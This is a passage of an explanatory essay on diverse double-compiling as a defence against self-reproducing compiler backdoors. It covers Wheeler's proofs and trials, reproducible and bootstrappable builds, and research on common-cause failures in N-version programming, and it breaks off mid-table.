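Proof 2, unlike proof 1, does not assume that the parent translates sA accurately. If sP contains a mistake that affects the translation of sA, the same error will appear in both cA and stage2, so they will still match.

A compiler may be nondeterministic if its output depends on random numbers, on where it stores data in memory, or on the order in which parallel tasks finish. Developers usually try to prevent this because such a compiler is hard to test. GCC, a widely used free compiler, lets users fix the starting value of its random numbers. The trusted compiler does not have to be deterministic. It could produce a different stage1 file on each run, as long as each one behaved as sP specifies.

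Proof 3 deals with the assumption that the parent is honest. If a "grandparent" compiler, cGP, built the parent, and if it translated sP accurately, then the parent corresponds to its source code:

```
cP = compile(sP, cGP)
accurately_translates(cGP, lsP, sP)
therefore exactly_correspond(cP, sP, lsP)
```

This follows from the same definition of correspondence as before. Wheeler keeps it separate because some compilers have no grandparent, for instance if a person translated the parent's source code into an executable by hand.

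Wheeler first wrote his proofs by hand, but he found them very hard to check or change, especially once he tried to allow for different machines. He planned only proof 1 and realised while working on it that he needed the other two. He used an automated theorem prover, prover9, to find the final versions and a separate program, ivy, to check every step. He used a third program, mace4, to confirm that each set of assumptions is consistent, since contradictory assumptions can prove anything. These checks give good reason to accept that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The examiner still has to determine in practice whether the assumptions are true of a particular compiler.

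### What a mismatch means

If stage2 and cA differ, at least one assumption of proof 2 is false, but the comparison alone does not show which one. The compiler under test may contain a backdoor, or the source code supplied may be the wrong version. The trusted compiler may have mistranslated sP, or a compiler may have stored the build time in its output. Examiners can look for the cause where the files differ, though Wheeler warns that this can take a long time with a large compiler.

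A mismatch does not even prove that cA fails to correspond to its source code. The converse of proof 1 would be:

```
exactly_correspond(cA, sA, lsA) → stage2 = cA
```

cA could do exactly what sA specifies and still differ from stage2. Somebody might have added unused data to the end of cA or inserted instructions that do nothing, or the supplier might have compiled sA with a sound compiler other than cP. A mismatch therefore calls for an investigation, while a match is strong evidence that cA corresponds to sA if the assumptions of proof 1 hold.

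### What "trusted" means

In DDC, trusting a compiler means having good reason to believe that it contains no triggers and payloads that would affect the result of this test. Wheeler allows the compiler to be very slow, full of bugs, unable to compile anything else, or even designed to sabotage other programs, as long as it translates sP accurately. On his web page, he distinguishes a trusted compiler, which someone relies on, from a trustworthy one, for which there is evidence that it deserves to be relied on. An examiner should choose a trustworthy compiler as the trusted one.

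In the example with compilers A and T, suppose that cT inserts a backdoor into banking software but leaves compilers alone. Then stage1 and stage2 will be clean, and the examiner will still discover that cA is corrupted. Now suppose that cT inserts a different backdoor from the one in cA into compiler A. If it reaches stage2, the files will not match, and the examiner will know something is wrong but not which compiler is to blame. If cT inserts exactly the same backdoor as the one in cA, stage1 will pass it on to stage2, the files will match, and the test will wrongly clear cA.

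In the 2005 paper, Wheeler requires only a reason to believe that any sabotage in the trusted tools does not act identically to possible sabotage in the compiler under test. In his dissertation, he requires that any sabotage in the trusted tools not affect the result at all. The looser 2005 condition is enough to prevent a false pass when the parent's source code is clean, but it still allows sabotage in cT to make an unsabotaged compiler fail the test.

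The examiner must also trust the machines, the program that compares the files, and the way cA and the source code were obtained. A corrupted operating system might run one version of cA but supply a clean copy whenever someone reads the file. Wheeler suggests shutting that system down and reading the file directly from its storage. The build instructions in sP normally call the original compiler, so the examiner has to edit them to call cT instead, and the formal model treats even this small edit as part of the trusted compiler.

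### Four kinds of diversity

The strongest reason to trust cT would be a formal proof that its executable is correct, along with proofs about the machines used, but such proofs are difficult for industrial compilers. An examiner could also apply DDC to cT, using another trusted compiler. That compiler would need checking too, and the process would end either at a compiler that nobody had checked in this way or in a circle of compilers used to check one another. Wheeler considers diversity a simpler and often much cheaper source of confidence, and describes four kinds.

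The trusted compiler, cT, should share as little code as possible with cA and cP, and preferably no common ancestor. Ideally, no version of cA or cP should ever have compiled cT, even when its developers first built it. Otherwise cA could have hidden code in cT that recognises compiler A's source code and restores the backdoor. Wheeler thinks such an attack would be difficult, partly because an attacker may not know that a new compiler exists when its developers first build it.

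A compiler that is much older than the one under test is unlikely to contain a trigger for it, because the attacker would have had to prepare for a program that did not yet exist. Using a newer compiler to check an older one gives less confidence. The examiner must also check that the old copy is genuine, for instance by using protected original disks or comparing copies that different people have kept. An old version of cA is a weaker choice, since both versions may have inherited the same sabotage.

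Running DDC on a different operating system and type of processor guards against sabotage in the original system's software and backdoors that work on only one kind of machine. An emulator can provide some of the same protection. Wheeler advises running nothing else on the machine and giving it little or no network access.

The examiner can also change the source code before cT compiles it, in ways that do not affect what the program does. Renaming variables or reordering independent statements may stop a trigger as narrow as Thompson's from matching the code. A more drastic method is to make the program produce extra, useless output and remove it afterwards. Any tool or person making these changes becomes part of the trusted compiler. Changing only the spacing adds a little diversity, but Wheeler does not think it is usually enough.

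Examiners can combine all four kinds. Wheeler supports them by reasoning about what an attacker would have to do, not with measured probabilities. In experiments, independently written programs have failed together more often than expected by chance, but he argues that this matters little when the aim is to detect deliberate, self-reproducing sabotage.

The examiner has another advantage, because the attacker usually has to act first. To be sure of passing DDC, an attacker would have to plant matching sabotage in every compiler the examiner might later choose, and keep it working as those compilers changed. The examiner needs only one compiler that the attacker missed. It could even be one that its owners keep secret, which would be extremely difficult to sabotage in advance.

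### Has the trust only moved?

Wheeler gives practical reasons for an examiner not to replace cA with the trusted compiler for all work. The trusted compiler may be expensive, produce slow programs, or produce code for the wrong processor. A small compiler with few features is easier to verify, but its lack of features may make it unsuitable for everyday work.

He also has a security reason for not using cT to build every new version of cA. An attacker who corrupted cT could then corrupt all later versions, so users would have replaced one compiler they had to trust completely with another. In DDC, people keep using cA and use cT only to check it, so an attacker has to corrupt both in matching ways to escape notice. Other people can repeat the test with different compilers after cA has been released, and the attacker would have to corrupt each of those compilers too.

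Gadi Evron, a security researcher, raised a more general objection in an exchange with Wheeler on the Secure Coding mailing list in November 2009. He wrote that the problem of trust extends far beyond compilers, and that at some point people have to take something "on blind faith". Wheeler replied that an examiner can treat the whole operating system as part of the compiler under test if its source code is available and a suitable trusted compiler can build it. He agreed that people must eventually accept some components as trustworthy enough, but he did not think this faith was blind if they had used a separate system to check the original one. Evron answered that they were then trusting the second system, so the process was endless.

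Evron is right that DDC does not eliminate trust, because the accuracy of cT is an unproven assumption of proof 1. But DDC greatly reduces what the examiner has to believe. Without it, users must believe that cA contains no hidden code affecting anything they compile. The examiner using DDC only has to believe that another compiler translated one program accurately on one occasion, and can choose that compiler after any attack on cA has taken place.

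Wheeler argues that the fundamental problem was the lack of a practical way to independently verify what one relies on. He does not think the problem was trust itself, since everyone in a modern society depends on other people. In his dissertation, he compares a successful test that uses an unproven trusted compiler to a legal proof, not a mathematical one. More tests with different compilers strengthen the case.

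### Somebody still has to read the source code

A match shows that cA does what sA specifies, but sA may specify something harmful. If a developer writes a backdoor into the source code, an uncompromised compiler will include it in the executable and DDC will find no difference. Wheeler gives a less extreme example from 2016, when users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was inserting calls into the programs it compiled that could report on the programs' use. This was on by default and poorly documented, and DDC could not typically have detected it.

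The examiner also has to read the parent's source code, because an attacker may have put a self-reproducing backdoor into the source of version 2 and removed it from the source of version 3. When testing version 3, the examiner uses the source of version 2 as sP. The trusted compiler accurately translates sP, including the backdoor, into stage1. Stage1 then inserts the backdoor into stage2, just as version 2 inserted it into cA, so stage2 and cA match even though the source of version 3 is clean.

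This does not contradict proof 1, which assumes that a correctly compiled parent translates sA accurately. That assumption is false here. Reviewers can see the backdoor only if they read sP. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and warns that people who read only the first and last versions of a compiler's source code will miss it. If sP and sA are similar, reviewers can save work by reading one in full and then checking every difference between them.

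A skilled attacker can also make harmful source code look innocent. In 2003 someone tried to add a two-line backdoor to Linux. It used "=", which changes a value in C, where a reader would expect "==", which compares two values. The developers caught it after their tools for tracking changes showed a discrepancy. Wheeler recommends automatically reformatting code before reviewing it, because some tricks rely on misleading layout. He also recommends using tools that flag or forbid easily confused expressions.

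## Diverse double-compiling on real compilers, and building from a tiny seed

Even with a proof, someone still had to show that the procedure could be carried out on a real compiler, and for years nobody had publicly tried. In 2004 a contributor to the GCC mailing list knew of no attempt, and another replied, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Wheeler quotes this exchange in his dissertation and reports trials on a small C compiler, a pair of small Lisp compilers and GCC.

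### Two false alarms from a small compiler

Wheeler's first trial, published in 2005, used the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), which Fabrice Bellard developed from his entry in a contest for obfuscated C programs. It is small and fast, and its licence lets other people repeat the experiment. On a Linux PC, Wheeler compiled tcc 0.9.20 with GCC 3.4.3, then used tcc to compile its own later versions, up to 0.9.22. The 0.9.22 executable was the suspect compiler, and GCC was the trusted one.

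GCC was therefore both the trusted compiler and the start of the chain that led to the suspect. If that copy of GCC had put a backdoor into tcc, it could have put the same one into the test result, and the two binaries would have matched. The trial could show that DDC works on real code, but it was weak evidence that tcc was clean.

The tcc executable passed the regeneration check but did not match the first DDC result. After much effort, Wheeler traced the difference to two faults, neither of them malicious.

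The first was a mistake in the way tcc 0.9.22 handled signed numbers. The processor can store a number from −128 to 127 in one byte instead of four, and tcc is meant to use the shorter form when it can. A copy of tcc built by GCC did this correctly. A copy built by tcc itself sometimes used the longer form, because tcc had mistranslated the line of its own source code that makes the choice. The two copies produced different bytes that did the same thing. This violated the assumption in proof 3 that the grandparent compiler is accurate. The defect was already on tcc's own to-do list, but Wheeler noticed the entry only after laboriously finding the cause.

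The second fault was in how the compiler stored a type of high-precision number. It reserved 12 bytes for each one but used only 10 and never gave the other two a value. Running programs did not use those two bytes, but their contents depended on the surrounding system, so the compiler's output did not meet proof 2's requirement that it be deterministic.

Wheeler changed tcc's source code slightly to avoid both faults and repeated the test. The hashes (short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents) of the compiler and its supporting library now matched those of the DDC results. He then treated the original tcc 0.9.22 as the next version after his corrected one. He read the few lines that differed, saw nothing malicious and compiled again.

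### A compiler with a known backdoor

Nobody had sabotaged tcc, so that trial could not show whether DDC catches an attack. Daniel Menascé, one of the dissertation's supervisors, asked Wheeler to try a malicious compiler. Goerigk had already written two suitable compilers in a dialect of Lisp, one correct and one with a backdoor. Wheeler converted both to Common Lisp, for which many independent compilers exist, and used one of those, GNU clisp, as the trusted compiler.

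Both of Goerigk's compilers correctly translated a factorial program. Both also passed the bootstrap test and reproduced themselves from the clean source code. They gave different results only for a special login program, which an examiner would have had to know about in advance.

DDC did not require such knowledge. The compiler it produced from the clean source code matched the correct compiler and differed from the corrupted one. When Wheeler listed the differences, he saw that the corrupted compiler checked its input for the pattern of a login program and inserted extra code if it found a match, which serves no legitimate purpose in a compiler.

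This case was easy to interpret because the compilers were tiny and their output was readable text for a simulated machine. In an industrial compiler, similar sabotage would appear as unexplained bytes in a very large file, and an examiner would have to work out what the bytes did.

### GCC, and the Fedora build nobody could repeat

Wheeler had hoped to test the GCC executable that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution that supplies most of its many programs as ready-made executables. His colleague Aaron Hatcher tried to reproduce Fedora's GCC from source, and Jakub Jelinek of Red Hat tried to find the information Hatcher needed, but they did not succeed. The project had not recorded every detail of the build, and some steps depended on software that was not part of the distribution. Nobody had missed these records before, because developers normally keep the finished files instead of rebuilding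 them.

Wheeler therefore built his own GCC executable to serve as the suspect. He chose version 11.0 of icc, a commercial compiler from Intel, as the trusted compiler. He thought the two were unlikely to share a backdoor because Intel would have seriously breached copyright by copying much of GCC's code into icc, and because an attacker would have had to compromise the work of two separate organisations.

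Wheeler had some trouble finding a version of GCC to test. The Intel compiler could not easily compile GCC 3.4.4, 4.0.4 or 4.1.2, and Fedora's own GCC 4.3 could not compile GCC 3.1.1. He settled on GCC 3.0.4. He tested only its C compiler and trusted the assembler, the linker (which joins pieces of compiled code) and the operating system.

To get a match, Wheeler had to use the same folder name for both builds, because GCC stored the full name of the folder in which it was built. The build instructions also used an old form of the `tail` command to skip the first 16 characters of a file, and newer versions treated the number as a file name. A setting restored the old behaviour.

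The third obstacle took a long time to find. According to its documentation, GCC's build process recompiles the whole compiler at each stage, but it skipped a library called libiberty because the compiled copy was newer than the source code and appeared to be up to date. The finished GCC therefore contained code produced by whichever compiler had started the process. That compiler was another version of GCC in one build and icc in the other, so the two finished compilers could not match. Wheeler forced the build to recompile the library, and the results were then identical bit for bit.

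This trial showed that DDC can work on a large industrial compiler. It did not show that any copy of GCC then in use was free of a trusting-trust attack, because Wheeler tested a copy he had built himself.

### Most of the work is explaining mismatches

Every mismatch in these trials was accidental, apart from the one caused by the backdoor in Goerigk's compiler. Others who have tried to match executables with their source code report similar experiences. Wheeler cites Jos van den Oever, who rebuilt a Debian package in 2013 and found that it differed from the published one only in timestamps and an identification number. Somebody else rebuilt TrueCrypt, an encryption program whose anonymous authors had aroused suspicion, and could explain every difference from the official executable.

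The developers of Steel Bank Common Lisp worked for years to make their compiler come out the same whichever compiler built it, mainly to find obscure bugs rather than sabotage. Wheeler lists some of the problems Christophe Rhodes described, such as different Lisp systems printing the same expression differently or returning the members of a set in a different order. Each system follows the language's rules, but the developers had unintentionally relied on details that the rules leave open.

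A mismatch therefore probably has an innocent explanation, but an examiner cannot assume so, and repeated false alarms might tempt people to stop investigating. Investigating is useful even when the cause is innocent, since it exposed defects in tcc and in GCC's build process that ordinary use had not revealed.

### Where the method becomes difficult

Timestamps cause trouble whenever a file format records when the file was made. In the tcc trial, Wheeler avoided the problem by comparing the pieces of the library before a trusted program packed them into a timestamped archive. An examiner can also give both builds the same time. Ignoring a difference is riskier, because the examiner then has to show that it cannot affect what the program does, which can be extremely difficult when an attacker may have chosen the difference.

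On his web page, Wheeler describes a looser standard called a semantically equivalent build. It allows differences that nobody expects to matter, such as dates or an extra `.gitignore` file, which normally tells a version-tracking tool which files to skip. A program could in theory run malicious code hidden in such a file, but the program's source code would then contain a very suspicious instruction. Wheeler recommends this standard to people deciding whether to install a package whose developers offer no reproducible build, though he regards an exact match as stronger evidence.

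A modern language may come with libraries so large that no second compiler can handle all of them. Wheeler points out that the trusted compiler has to handle only what the parent compiler's source code uses, so compiler authors can help by using little of the libraries. If no suitable second compiler exists, someone can adapt or write one.

Developers preparing a release of a distribution may update the compiler several times without recompiling everything else. Two programs in the same release may then come from different compilers, one of them perhaps an intermediate version that the project never released, so an examiner has to find out which compiler built each program. Some systems also modify executables after installation to make them start faster, so the examiner must copy the executables before that happens. Some reuse the results of earlier compilations to save time, and the examiner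 must turn this feature off.

A match applies only to the specific executable tested. Another executable with the same name and version number could be malicious, so Wheeler recommends publishing the hashes of the tested executable and its source code. He expects few people to run the test themselves. Organisations that many people trust could run it for them, and anybody could then compare a downloaded file with the published hash.

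DDC is hardest to apply to hardware. It can be applied to a processor's microcode and to the software that starts a computer, because both are programs, but the chip itself has no bytes to compare. An examiner would need something like an electron microscope to decide whether two chips are the same, and even genuine chips differ because of small defects. Manufacturers also adjust the layout of chips without telling the designers, whose contracts may forbid them to see the details. Verifying one chip doesn't show that the next one from the same factory is good. Wheeler mentions an X-ray technique, reported in 2019, that might one day reveal a whole chip's structure without damaging it. But researchers have shown that a hardware backdoor can need as little as one logic gate, one of a chip's basic working units.

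An attacker could get a sabotaged compiler through DDC only by controlling the test machine, the copy of the compiler submitted for testing, or the trusted compiler. Controlling the trusted compiler is even harder than planting matching sabotage in many compilers. Examiners might use any of those compilers to check any other, so Wheeler reasons that each would have to preserve its own sabotage and also protect the sabotage in the others.

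### Reproducible builds

Hatcher and Jelinek failed because of missing records. A movement for reproducible builds has since tried to make such records and exact rebuilding a normal part of publishing software. The project defines a build as reproducible if any party can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies from the same source code, build environment and build instructions (Levsen 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*).

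Independent rebuilding lets outsiders check the distributor. In the SolarWinds attack, malware on the company's build system inserted a backdoor into its Orion product during compilation. Wheeler argues that independent rebuilding is the right defence against such an attack, because a clean machine would have produced a different executable.

But like the regeneration check, a reproducible build does not detect a trusting-trust attack, because the "build environment" includes the compiler and everyone who repeats the build uses the same one. Wheeler calls reproducible builds a precondition for DDC, which deliberately changes the compiler but still needs an exact match at the end.

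Levsen has worked on the problem since 2014. His slide on the common causes of failure lists timestamps six times, then the names of build folders, and then "all the rest". He adds that the rest might include backdoors. Developers now have tools for these problems that Wheeler lacked in 2009. The SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH convention gives build programs a fixed date. The diffoscope program shows where two files differ, and Wheeler writes that he wishes he had had it.

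When a machine run by Debian, a large Linux distribution, builds a package, it saves a description of the build environment. Since 2024, a service called reproduce.debian.net has used these descriptions to rebuild the packages that Debian distributes and check whether the results match. In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs matched in "forky", the version in preparation, compared with 95.6% in the previous version, "trixie".

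A second set of tests varies the build conditions to find out what can change the resulting package. These tests are harder to pass, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others. Reproducible Builds, the project that runs them, found that 96.3% of forky's packages for 64-bit PCs were reproducible in October 2025. By June 2026 the share had fallen to 95.4%, and the number of packages that failed to match had risen from 761 to 1,256.

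Debian's policy had said since 2017 that packages *should* be reproducible, and in May 2026 Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". The software that admits packages to the next release, forky, now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that are no longer reproducible. Gevers said in a follow-up message that maintainers could ask for exceptions. According to Levsen, packages that have never been reproducible may stay for now, but he asked his audience whether the release after forky should exclude them all.

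The last few per cent matter more than their number suggests, because an attacker hiding a change in an executable would do best to choose one of them. In forky they come from about 500 source packages for 64-bit PCs alone. The checks also depend on who performs them. Levsen counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian. He asked his listeners, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" and urged them to set up more.

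### From 357 bytes to GCC

Independent rebuilders can produce byte-for-byte identical files and still have started from the same unexamined compiler. A distribution has to start from a set of ready-made executables, usually including a compiler, a shell to run commands and some basic utilities. In Guix, a Linux distribution that describes in code how to build all its packages, these files once came to about 250 MB. The Guix manual's chapter *The Full-Source Bootstrap* calls inspecting them "next to impossible".

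The bootstrappable builds movement tries to make this starting set, or seed, as small as possible. Guix first roughly halved its seed by removing GCC and some related tools and building them with GNU Mes, a much simpler compiler. A second reduction brought the seed down to about 60 MB. In 2023 the developers also replaced the prebuilt Mes, as Nieuwenhuizen describes in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*. More than 22,000 packages could then be traced back to a 357-byte program.

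That program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) and writes the byte that each pair stands for. It ignores comments. One line of its own source code looks like this:

```
58    # POP_EAX ; Get the number of arguments
```

Only the "58" is code. It becomes a single byte that makes the processor fetch a stored value, and the rest of the line is a comment explaining this. Every pair of digits in the source becomes one byte of the executable, in the same order, so a person can compare the two by hand. Guix's developers therefore treat the 357-byte executable as if it were source code.

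Each program in the chain makes it possible to write the next one in a more convenient form. These are the main steps on the way to GCC:

| Program | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1 and hex2 | Work out positions in the code from labels, so that programmers need not count bytes |
| M0 | Accepts names for instructions in place of their numbers |
| cc_x86 and M2-Planet | Compile small subsets of C |
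| GNU Mes | Runs programs in the language Scheme, including a C compiler |
| tcc | Compiles most ordinary C |
| GCC 2.95.3 | Compiles the older tools needed for a later GCC |
| GCC 4.9.4 | Builds the more conventional part of the system |

The programs before Mes belong to a package called stage0-posix. Mes is still small enough for a determined person to read, with a Scheme interpreter of about 5,000 lines of simple C. Its C compiler, written in Scheme, can build a modified tcc, which is then used to build GCC.

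Guix started from more than 357 bytes, because it also used a ready-made interpreter called Guile, of about 25 MB, to run the first builds. Nieuwenhuizen lists removing Guile as unfinished work. Cascadian, in *GNU Mes 0.25 released*, thinks a person could in theory give the build instructions by hand instead. That would leave the running kernel, the core of the operating system, as the only ready-made program needed.

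The live-bootstrap project follows much the same route outside Guix. Ecosyste.ms' *live-bootstrap*, a catalogue entry, describes a working chain from the same seed to a complete GCC. Preparing the process still requires other software, which the project's own description calls an unsolved problem. In the exchange *Re: diverse double-compilation* (HW42, 2023; Štikonas, 2023), Andrius Štikonas, one of the project's developers, said that even the kernel can start from a program of about 200 bytes. He meant builder-hex0, a very simple kernel for PCs that can take the chain as far as tcc. He accepted that users must still trust the hardware, its built-in software and some means of entering the first bytes.

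Modern software makes such chains harder to build. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and building the standard C library for Linux has required Python since 2018. The Guix chain therefore has to pass through old versions such as GCC 2.95.3, which does not support newer processor designs such as RISC-V, so developers have had to add that support to other old programs. In 2023 Guix's full chain worked only on PCs.

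Even with a tiny seed, the rest of the chain is large. A backdoor in the source code of any intermediate program could reproduce itself in everything built afterwards, like the "pop-up" attack on DDC. To check for one, readers would have to examine the altered tcc, the old versions of GCC and many supporting tools. They would at least be reading source code, but few people could claim to have read all of it.

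### DDC after Wheeler's trials

Mes is also the subject of DDC's best-known practical use. In 2019, when Guix still began with a ready-made copy of Mes, developers wanted evidence that this copy contained no backdoor. They rebuilt it on Guix, Nix and Debian with three different major versions of GCC and got identical files. Later they also used tcc. Reproducible Builds (2019) called such results "early steps" and announced plans to try Clang and Microsoft's C compiler. Those would have provided stronger evidence, since neither is a version of GCC.

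When asked whether the GNU Mes rebuild was really DDC, Wheeler replied that it "definitely" was, in a message quoted in *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!* (Cascadian, 2020). In *Proof of DDC*, Foxboron (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, called it the first proof outside academic work, as far as the people involved knew. Wheeler writes on his own page that it increases confidence only to a limited extent. Three of the tests used versions of the same compiler, and the distributions had closely related kernels and standard libraries.

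Students have extended the method. In his 2018 thesis at the University of Oslo, Yrjan Skrimstad put a trusting-trust backdoor into the Go compiler and detected it by DDC with three different starting compilers. In 2023 Niklas Rosencrantz, at KTH in Stockholm, applied the attack and the defence to an imagined theft of Bitcoin. But Mes is the only real-world application that Wheeler describes on his page, which he was still updating in 2026. A few interested people have done DDC a few times, but it has not become routine the way reproducible builds have in a major distribution.

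### A second compiler, or one small enough to read

Nieuwenhuizen argues that if people should always be able to build software from source, the trusting-trust attack is "only a symptom" of an incomplete bootstrap. On this view, the proper response to a suspicious compiler is to stop depending on its executable, whereas DDC keeps the executable and looks for evidence about it.

DDC requires the examiner to believe that the trusted compiler, which they may be unable to read, does not share the suspect compiler's sabotage. Building from a readable seed requires no second compiler, and the examiner can inspect the seed itself. But somebody has to maintain and read a long chain of source code, some of it decades old.

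A completed bootstrap gives its users a new GCC whose history they can examine, but it doesn't show whether the GCC they were using before was compromised. DDC can clear that older executable or give grounds for investigating it. This requires a suitable second compiler, but not rebuilding an entire system from the lowest level. Neither method helps if the harmful code is in the source and nobody recognises it.

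In practice, DDC and bootstrapping can each supply what the other lacks. Wheeler sees DDC as a way to check the few executables that bootstrapping cannot remove. A second tool is useful even for the smallest seed. In *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, a programmer describes writing JavaScript code that generates a Brainfuck version of hex0. Brainfuck is a language with only eight commands. Given hex0's source code, this version produced a file identical to hex0, so the check did not have to rely on hex0 itself or on one person checking by eye.

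A bootstrapped GCC could also serve as the trusted compiler in DDC. It would share much of its source code with the GCC under test, which Wheeler normally advises against. But his advice is aimed at sabotage passed on through executables, and a compiler built up from hex0 would not have inherited any from an earlier GCC. Cascadian hopes for a bootstrap that includes DDC as one of its steps. Laurent Huberdeau's *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell* (2026), which Wheeler lists as related work, starts instead from the standard command language of Unix systems. Several groups have written interpreters for that language, so people could start the same readable chain with different interpreters and compare the resulting compilers.

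## How often independent checkers fail together

DDC and the bootstrapping projects compare results reached by separate routes. A match is good evidence only if those routes are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Engineers of aircraft, railway and nuclear systems had already faced this problem with accidental errors. A common-cause failure occurs when several checkers fail on the same case for a shared reason.

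N-version programming is meant to protect a system against mistakes in its software. Several teams separately write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the versions on every input, and the system acts on the majority answer. With only two versions, a disagreement can serve as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways' signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed.

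If each of two versions of a program fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will fail on only one input in a million. Some advocates thought that voting would make up for less reliable versions, and one proposal was to buy mail-order software from hobbyists. All of this assumed that versions fail independently, which nobody had properly tested.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

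*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

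Knight and Leveson's experiment produced 27 versions of a program, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. They ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual event, and they estimated that a million such events would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

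Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, the average failure rate was about 0.0007, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of the inputs. However, 1,255 inputs defeated more than one version:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that only about 126 inputs would have defeated more than one. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson calculated

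```
z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))
```

Here K is the 1,255 shared failures, n is the million inputs, and P is the probability, assuming independence, that an input causes more than one version to fail. The test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching does not seem to explain them. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all the same inputs.

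About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification. The programmers worked alone but found the same parts of the problem difficult.

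Voting among three versions still reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 for single versions to about 0.00004, though independent failures would have given about 0.000001. Reliability also varied widely around these averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

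### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, disputed the result, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

One objection was that the experiment had tested careless programming. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and thought a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Mark Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs beforehand, and that the 200 tests were used only to decide which programs were good enough for the experiment. Their versions also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Better testing might not have helped much.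 In a study by Shimeall and Leveson, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures, perhaps because test designers overlook the same things as programmers.

The critics also had a rival result from a UCLA experiment, in which Avizienis and colleagues had produced flight-control programs in six programming languages. Only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They could find no test of independence in the published results. The specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

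NASA led another experiment, which used 20 programs from four universities. The researchers did test whether the programs failed independently, and they also rejected that hypothesis. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part.

The reply makes a convincing case that independence cannot be assumed. It does not settle how often programs written by professional teams would fail together on a large system, because all these university experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson limited their own conclusion to the one problem they studied, but they noted that a participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

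### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation a year before the 1986 paper, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagined a population of all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each possible input, or case, x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Most programmers would find a case with a high θ difficult.

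Two teams that work separately are like two random draws from this population. On a particular case x, each version fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the cases that occur in use gives:

```
P(one version fails)  = E[θ]  = μ
P(both fail)          = E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ)
```

E is the average, and the last step uses the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − μ². If the two versions failed independently, the result would be μ² alone. Variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case that arises is equally difficult. Otherwise, two versions will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicated and shared nothing.

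Suppose that 2% of cases are hard, with θ = 0.5, and that no version ever fails on the other 98%:

```
μ        = 0.02 × 0.5  = 0.01
μ²       = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
E[θ²]    = 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005
```

Both versions fail on one case in 200, fifty times as often as the one in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent. If the first version fails, the case must be a hard one, so the probability that the second also fails rises from 1% to 50%.

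Majority voting does not help in this example. On a hard case, the majority is as likely to be wrong as right, whether there are three versions or 101, so the system still fails on 1% of cases. If θ were 0.6 on the hard cases, adding versions would make the system worse. Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder example, in which the average failure rate is 0.0002 and only a tenth of all versions fail on even the hardest cases. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen. They had to invent the values of θ because hardly any data existed.

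Even very reliable versions can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, because their few failures may fall on the same cases.

### Deliberately unlike methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both versions come from the same population, so the same cases are difficult for both. Project managers can try to change this by making the teams use different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own measure of difficulty, θA or θB. The probability that a version from each method fails is then

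```
P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = μA μB + Cov(θA, θB)
```

The covariance, Cov(θA, θB), is positive if cases that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Unlike the variance in the earlier formula, it can be negative, in which case the two methods fail together less often than independence predicts.

To extend the earlier example, suppose that each method fails with probability θ = 0.5 on its own hard 2% of cases and never fails elsewhere. Each method then has an average failure rate of 0.01, and how often they fail together depends on how much the two sets of hard cases overlap.

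| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Covariance | P(both fail) |
|---|---|---|
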